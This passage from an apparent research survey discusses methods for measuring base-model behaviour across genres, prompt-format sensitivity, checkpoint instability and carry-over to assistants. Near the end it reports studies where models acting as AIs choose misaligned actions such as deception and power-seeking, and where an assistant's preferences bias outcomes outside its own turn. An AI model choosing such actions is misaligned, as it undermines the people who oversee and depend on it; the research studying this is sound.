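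Researchers can measure Tom's answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, or by sampling continuations and grading them. Each method misses some behaviour.

| Behaviour | What option probabilities can miss | What sampled text can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Any false claim that isn't among the options | False answers in continuations that stop before Tom answers |
| Toxic text | Most of it, since there is no fixed list of toxic continuations | Insults too rare to appear in the sample |
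| Competence | Answers that need written working | Ability that doesn't show because the text changes subject |
| An AI character's choices | Actions that nobody thought to offer | Decisions that come after the sample ends |

Researchers can detect very rare answers by measuring the probability the model assigns to each option, which has no sampling noise. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 continuations takes about 30,000 samples to find with 95% confidence, but researchers can compute the probability of a fixed phrase from a single run of the model.

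A fixed answer such as "Yes" or "No" may rarely occur in a given genre. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03% and "No" a probability of 0.01% as the first word of Tom's reply in a forum thread. Comparing only these two would suggest that Tom says yes 75% of the time, even though 99.96% of the probability is on other openings, such as "lol" or "My uncle". Researchers can guard against this by reporting the total probability of the options and writing them in the style of each genre. Lettered options work poorly here because adding "A" and "B" to a short story turns it into a quiz.

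Sampled text can show behaviour that nobody anticipated, but only if the model writes well enough to grade. Fan and colleagues decided that their 1.5-billion-parameter base models wrote free-form answers to quiz questions too poorly for meaningful evaluation, so they used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options instead. They also had GPT-4o grade continuations of 50 other prompts for qualities such as coherence. Even with a larger model, many continuations will not answer the question. If 40% of forum continuations and 90% of encyclopedia continuations give an answer, the share of false answers depends heavily on whether the researcher counts the continuations without one, so researchers should report the share both with and without them.

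Graders can also make different mistakes in different genres, as toxicity scorers do with quoted insults. It helps to use both methods on some of the questions and check whether options with higher probabilities also appear more often in the samples. If this holds in FAQ pages but not in short stories, the option probabilities for short stories don't measure what Tom would say.

### Finding realistic documents

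A chat model can quickly write the same content in different genres. For *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about pairs of behaviours in six styles: encyclopedia entries, research notes, FAQs, plain web prose, novel excerpts and news articles. These documents were training data, but similar instructions would produce matched prefixes for testing base models.

The disadvantage of having a chat model write the contexts is that a base model might recognise the style and continue as a chatbot would. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, found the phrase "a testament to the" 163 times per million words in a collection of English text by language models, and not once in the human texts it was based on. Most of the uses came from post-trained models. Six genres written by one chat model might therefore differ less to a base model than to a human reader.

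Linguists have collected human texts with genre labels for decades, and Milička and colleagues turned two such collections into prefixes. They took 500 texts from a British English collection and 676 from a Czech one, and gave language models the first 500 words of each. The rest of each text, about 1,500 words in English, is the human author's own continuation. A prefix of 500 English words is about 670 tokens, compared with about 12 in *RealToxicityPrompts*, so it gives the model far more evidence about the genre. But 500 texts spread over many genres are too few for a study that needs 435 independent prefixes in each of six genres.

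The continuations are public, so researchers could score them for false claims or toxicity without running a model. They include texts by two base models, OpenAI's davinci-002 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The published tables count 1.6% of the Llama base model's English continuations, about eight texts, as refusals, compared with none for its post-trained version. These texts need a closer look because they may only have ended early.

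For larger numbers of documents, researchers can use a program that labels web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as news articles, comment sections, creative writing and encyclopedia-style articles. Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. A researcher can therefore vary the genre while keeping the topic the same, for example by selecting only health pages, which should still include many formats.

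Wettig and colleagues also tried grouping pages automatically by similarity, but this worked less well for formats. The groups matched the topic categories (0.46 on the same scale) much better than the format categories (0.13). The final labels come from a small classifier trained to reproduce those of a large chat model. On pages where the chat model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% in the worst category. Researchers should therefore read at least a sample of the pages before using them as prefixes. The categories are also rather broad. For example, "creative writing" includes poems and song lyrics as well as short stories.

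Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a different classifier with nine main registers (linguists' term for kinds of text used in particular situations). Their English web data contains about 314 billion tokens of discussion forums but only 32 billion of interviews and speeches. Instead of varying the prefix, they trained a separate small model on each register. The model trained on instructions and recipes did well on questions about physical objects but scored barely above chance on tests of world knowledge.

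A model trained only on forums gives a rough idea of what a forum source would write, though it can't show how a prefix changes the behaviour of a model trained on many sources. If an ordinary base model of the same size made far fewer false claims in forum threads than the forum-only model did, the prefix might not have fully led the ordinary model to write as a forum source would.

Fan and colleagues used the labels from Wettig and colleagues differently, placing them before each document during training. On CommonsenseQA, adding a suitable label raised the resulting model's score from 42.6% to 46.0%, with the questions unchanged. However, each label gave both a topic and a format, so the result doesn't separate their effects, and an ordinary base model hasn't learned to use such labels.

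### Does the model stay in the genre?

If a base model drifts out of a genre after two sentences, its later behaviour says little about that genre. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička and colleagues compared the models' continuations with the human ones on 67 features of English, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns. A standard method combines these features into six dimensions, one of which separates narrative from non-narrative text. For each dimension $d$, they calculated

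$$b_d=\frac{\text{average of (human continuation}-\text{model continuation)}}{\text{standard error of the change between the two halves of the human texts}}$$

The denominator matters because human authors also change style within a text. In the English collection, the second parts of the texts were on average more informational and less conversational than the first.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. Its style differed from the human continuations by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The older davinci-002 shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions, but by similar amounts in all genres. Post-trained models generally did worse, and the post-trained Llama failed completely on some texts. No base model worked properly in Czech.

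These results suggest that a large base model can keep to an English genre for a page or more. But the main score averages over all texts, so if a model made fiction too informational and news too conversational, the errors could cancel out. The researchers could tell from plots of individual texts by genre that davinci-002 had no strong genre effects, but the paper doesn't give a separate score for each genre. A continuation of a forum post can also have the right proportion of pronouns and past-tense verbs while making much more accurate claims than a real forum user would.

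Researchers can run a genre classifier on the continuations to check whether each one stayed in the intended genre. They should report the behaviour for all continuations as well as for those that stayed in the genre. Dropping the rest could bias the comparison, for example if the model tends to leave the short story genre whenever a character is about to threaten someone.

### Searching beyond a list of genres

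A crossed design tests only the contexts that somebody thought of. To look further, researchers can use activation directions like those for refusal or the assistant character. They run the model once on each of, say, 100,000 web pages and measure how far its activation $a(x)$ at the end of page $x$ points along the direction $v$:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then sample continuations from the highest-scoring pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 leads to the behaviour 20% of the time and the others never do. One continuation from each of 435 random pages would produce an average of 0.09 cases. If half of the relevant pages are among the top 1,000 scores, 435 pages from that group would produce about four. (These numbers are also invented.)

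A high score doesn't show that the behaviour will occur. A direction for hostility might respond to a news report about bullying as strongly as to an angry post, and a direction found in chat transcripts might miss the behaviour in poetry. Researchers should therefore also sample from some random and low-scoring pages. They need a direction for the behaviour before they start, so this method only finds new contexts for behaviours they already know about.

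Another approach is to have a second model write the prefixes. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to produce readable prompts that lead another model to a chosen behaviour. They compare the task to Bayesian inference, which for a base model would mean looking for prefixes that score highly on

$$P(\text{prefix}\mid\text{behaviour})\propto P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{prefix})\;P(\text{prefix})$$

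The last factor favours prefixes that look like ordinary text. Without it, the search could end up with strings of characters that no one would write. The search also needs a rule against prefixes that already contain the behaviour, because an angry thread, for example, can easily produce an angry reply.

This kind of search can show that a context exists, but not how common it is. The rate it measures will also be too high, because a search that tries thousands of prefixes and keeps the best will keep some that scored well by chance. To get a fair estimate, researchers can work out what the successful prefixes have in common, such as a customer complaint addressed to a machine, and collect new documents that fit the description. They can then add these to the crossed design as a seventh genre, with new questions and continuations.

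## How far can such findings be trusted and carried over?

A context effect found in one base model may disappear when the punctuation changes or after a little more training. In a 2023 test, the base model LLaMA-2-7B sorted passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. Removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Post-training preserves some context effects and shrinks or reverses others.

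### Genre or punctuation?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They wrote each task in ten layouts that differed only in details such as capitalisation, spacing, punctuation and option numbering, and kept the solved examples and their order the same. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate it.

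Some of a 7.5-point gap is probably chance. If ten layouts were equally good and the model had a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, the best and worst layouts would still differ by about five points on average, or less if the layouts tend to fail on the same questions. Chance can't explain a 76-point gap. Guessing among four kinds of stereotype would score about 25%, so with a score of 4.3%, it is more likely that the colons tipped the model towards particular wrong labels than that they made it guess.

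These models are old, and a brief search found no recent repeat of the experiment on base models, only newer work on language models in general. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) studies the character that separates solved examples in a prompt. Telling the model which separator the prompt uses raised average performance by 1.5% to 27.9%. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tests whether layouts matter only because some are longer. Its average sensitivity score was 0.391 for all prompts and 0.394 for groups of prompts whose lengths differed by at most 5%, so length is probably not the cause.

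All this is awkward for anyone comparing genres, since a forum thread and an encyclopedia entry also differ in their colons and line breaks. The obvious remedy is to write several layouts for each genre. If the rate of a behaviour varies between layouts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each genre has $k$ layouts, the standard error of the difference between two genres is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

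With a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 8.5 points for one layout per genre and 3 points for eight. A 10-point difference between genres would mean little in the first case and quite a lot in the second. (This ignores the ordinary sampling error within each layout.)

Punctuation can also be a real clue to genre, so removing all its influence would be a mistake. A better test is to swap the punctuation of the forum thread and the encyclopedia entry. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) has a useful pattern for this, changing only the mark between a label and its text or only the space between two fields. If the forum's wording still produces folk answers about cracked knuckles after the swap, punctuation isn't responsible. If the encyclopedia's wording now produces them with the forum's punctuation, the researcher still has to find out whether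 the model treats that punctuation as a sign of a forum or just reacts to it.

Adding clues one at a time would help to show whether a model is inferring the genre or reacting to arbitrary layout changes. If it infers the genre, each extra forum-like clue should push the rate in the same direction. Arbitrary layout changes don't have such a consistent effect. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three accuracy scores were in random order.

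The same problem affects studies of a model's activations. On every task that Sclar and colleagues examined, a classifier could identify from LLaMA-2-7B's activations which of ten layouts a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy. A probe that seems to identify genre might therefore be detecting layout instead.

Layout can change which model looks better. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. To support a claim that larger models respond more strongly to genre, researchers would need to test each model with several layouts.

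### Neighbouring checkpoints

Even with a perfectly controlled prompt, results can depend on which training checkpoint is tested. On sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, the larger Olmo 3 model's score fell from 81% to 0% and recovered within about 40 billion tokens of training. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in both Olmo 3 and Apertus on six kinds of test, most of which set a tempting pattern against the right answer.

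One of these tests measures whether a model's answers depend on what is true or on what sounds true. The examples in the prefix are obviously true or obviously false, such as a claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, while the test claims are surprising truths or common misconceptions. For example, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, but this sounds wrong, so a model that follows what sounds true will reject it. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during training, so a checkpoint that seems to follow the truth may come just before or after one that follows plausibility.

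In another test, about character, Wen and colleagues gave the model between 90 and 102 questions and answers about the life of an unnamed historical figure. For Adolf Hitler, the answers mention that he travels under the alias "Wolf" and has a dog called Blondi. The model then had to name the person and give further facts, such as the name of his doctor. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the larger Olmo 3 model named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further facts swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

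Each figure is based on only five test questions, sampled 200 times each, so one question can move the score by 20 points or more. Even so, a fall from 95% to 20% means that most of the answers changed from right to wrong.

The high scores are good evidence that a base model can infer a source from a prefix alone, because the model supplied facts missing from the text about a person the text never named. However, the model could also have produced those answers through direct associations between such facts, without inferring a source. The low scores suggest that naming a person doesn't reliably lead the model to reproduce the rest of that person's character.

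#### Could it be noise?

Wen and colleagues checked several more mundane explanations. Scores on ten common datasets stayed steady throughout training, so the checkpoints were otherwise sound. They averaged every result over four random selections of examples. In every test except the one with historical figures, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so badly formatted output can't have affected those scores.

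The difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers showed the same swings as accuracy, so the jumps in accuracy aren't an artefact of counting right answers. Such an artefact was possible because accuracy can jump when a small change in probability makes the right answer slightly more likely than the wrong one.

The study also tested whether each checkpoint had captured only a momentary fluctuation in the model. One more training step on random text made almost no difference, even with a high learning rate. Merging five checkpoints into one model reduced the swings without removing them.

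Their explanation is that simple pattern-copying and more general methods compete for limited room in the network, and the most recent training text determines which prevails. In one test, they continued training a single checkpoint on text chosen to favour either copying or doing the sums, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction. This supports the claim that the text matters, though only for one checkpoint, and it doesn't show that limited room is the reason.

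#### Results from a single checkpoint

Writing more versions of a prefix does not show whether a result holds across checkpoints. In a test where the examples label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", Wen and colleagues found that scores on paraphrases of the same reviews rose and fell together across checkpoints. A researcher could therefore write fifty versions of a prefix and get a small margin of error for a result that holds for only one checkpoint. Using different material helps more, because scores on two separate collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43.

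With an open model, it makes sense to test several checkpoints spread over the later part of training and report each score, because an average of 81% and 0% describes neither checkpoint. Many companies publish only a final base model, and claims based on it should be limited to that model rather than extended to its whole family.

It is unclear how much this matters for genre, because Wen and colleagues did not compare genres. Like their tests, a forum thread full of wrong answers contains a pattern that is easy to copy. An ordinary encyclopedia entry has no such pattern, so results there may well be as steady as those on the common datasets.

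### From base model to assistant

Differences between base models can survive post-training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the second 29.8%. After general post-training, they scored 53% and 21% on a test of whether their safety training held up under attack. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final base model. Most pairs would presumably differ less, because these two checkpoints were extremes.

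Tice and colleagues measured how often their models, acting as an AI, chose a misaligned action before and after post-training. They gave each model the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples, and then a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AIs. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training.

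The post-training might have closed more of the gap if its safety examples had covered the same topics as the test. Tice and colleagues point out that those examples were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about topics such as deception and seeking power.

The model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining made slightly more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer after it. Choosing between the two base models by their test scores would therefore have meant picking the one that became the more misaligned assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues argued about 4chan data and toxicity. The reversal could also be chance, since each model was trained only once and the base scores were only six points apart. Misaligned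 examples added only at the end of pretraining did have a lasting bad effect.

A large difference between base models is worth taking seriously as a warning about the assistants made from them, but a small difference predicts very little about how those assistants will behave.

#### Outside the assistant's turn

An assistant can still write like a base model when its prompt doesn't look like a conversation. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, with closing brackets and a Python version number. This is one example, but they say completions outside dialogue generally look very similar to a base model's.

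This can happen even inside a chat. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. Programmers use that notation to mark where a user's message will go, so the model apparently treated the conversation as code.

Other results show the assistant's preferences in text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one, the user's turn asks for a probability problem about dice if a coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails, then stops just before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

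Marks and colleagues repeated the coin-flip test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin went with which task. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the side assigned to the task it preferred, so a general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the bias. Sonnet 4.5's base model usually gave each side about 50%, so testing only the base model would have given a researcher no reason to expect the bias.

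The dialogue frame can't fully explain why the coin flip and the cat request turned out differently, even though only the coin flip was inside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no dialogue, the model always changed the subject.

The coin-flip result has several possible explanations. The assistant's traits may carry over into every character the model writes, the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like, or the model may have preferences of its own, apart from any character. The result fits all three, but it counts against the view that post-training changes only what the assistant says in its own turns.

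### The same stories before and after post-training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through post-training by having it finish human stories. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written in guided workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Each story stopped 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the way through, and each version of the model wrote five continuations. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in every sentence.

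The base model received only the story. The later versions received the story in a chat template with an instruction to continue it, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of training and prompt. Li and colleagues therefore also gave the base model the instruction in plain text. The table shows the share of sentences that the classifier labelled as conflict, surprise or curiosity.

| Who continued the story | New Yorker | Workshops | StoryStar |
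|---|---|---|---|
| The human author | 41.0% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Base model, story only | 79.0% | 44.6% | 37.1% |
| Base model, with instruction | 68.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| After training on example responses | 36.5% | 23.3% | 31.3% |
| After all post-training | 20.7% | 18.7% | 16.9% |

The difference between the collections was larger in the base model than in human writing, and post-training nearly erased it. The gap between *The New Yorker* and StoryStar was about 18 points for human authors, 42 for the base model and 4 for the finished chat model. With the instruction, the base model's gap was still 32 points, so the instruction explains only a small part of the change. Base models from three other companies also wrote more emotional continuations than their chat versions did in all three collections. For this behaviour at least, genre's effect in a base model would be a poor estimate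 of its effect in the assistant.

In the *New Yorker* stories, the prompt mattered far more for style than for emotion. Li and colleagues measured how much writing style varied from one continuation to the next, with the human level set at 1. The base model scored 3.02 when given only the story and 0.70 when the instruction was added. The first stage of post-training lowered this to 0.52, so the instruction produced over 90% of the apparent drop in style variation, compared with about a quarter of the drop for emotion. In the other two collections, the instruction barely changed the base model's style.

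The base model's *New Yorker* results need a closer look. Its continuations averaged about 6 sentences, compared with 55 for the human authors, and the classifier labelled 47% of its sentences as conflict, compared with 20% of the humans'. Li and colleagues think the high share of conflict probably reflects too much emotional writing in web text. But that should have affected the other collections too, where the base model's share was within about a percentage point of the human one. Perhaps the model often switched from the story to something else, such as a review, or the classifier mislabelled the fragments it wrote. Someone would have to read a sample to find out.

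The missing comparison would test a chat model given only the story, without the template or the instruction. The cat example suggests that the model might then write much more like its base model. If so, the flattening would come largely from the assistant transcript, and a plain page of fiction might still restore the base model's range.
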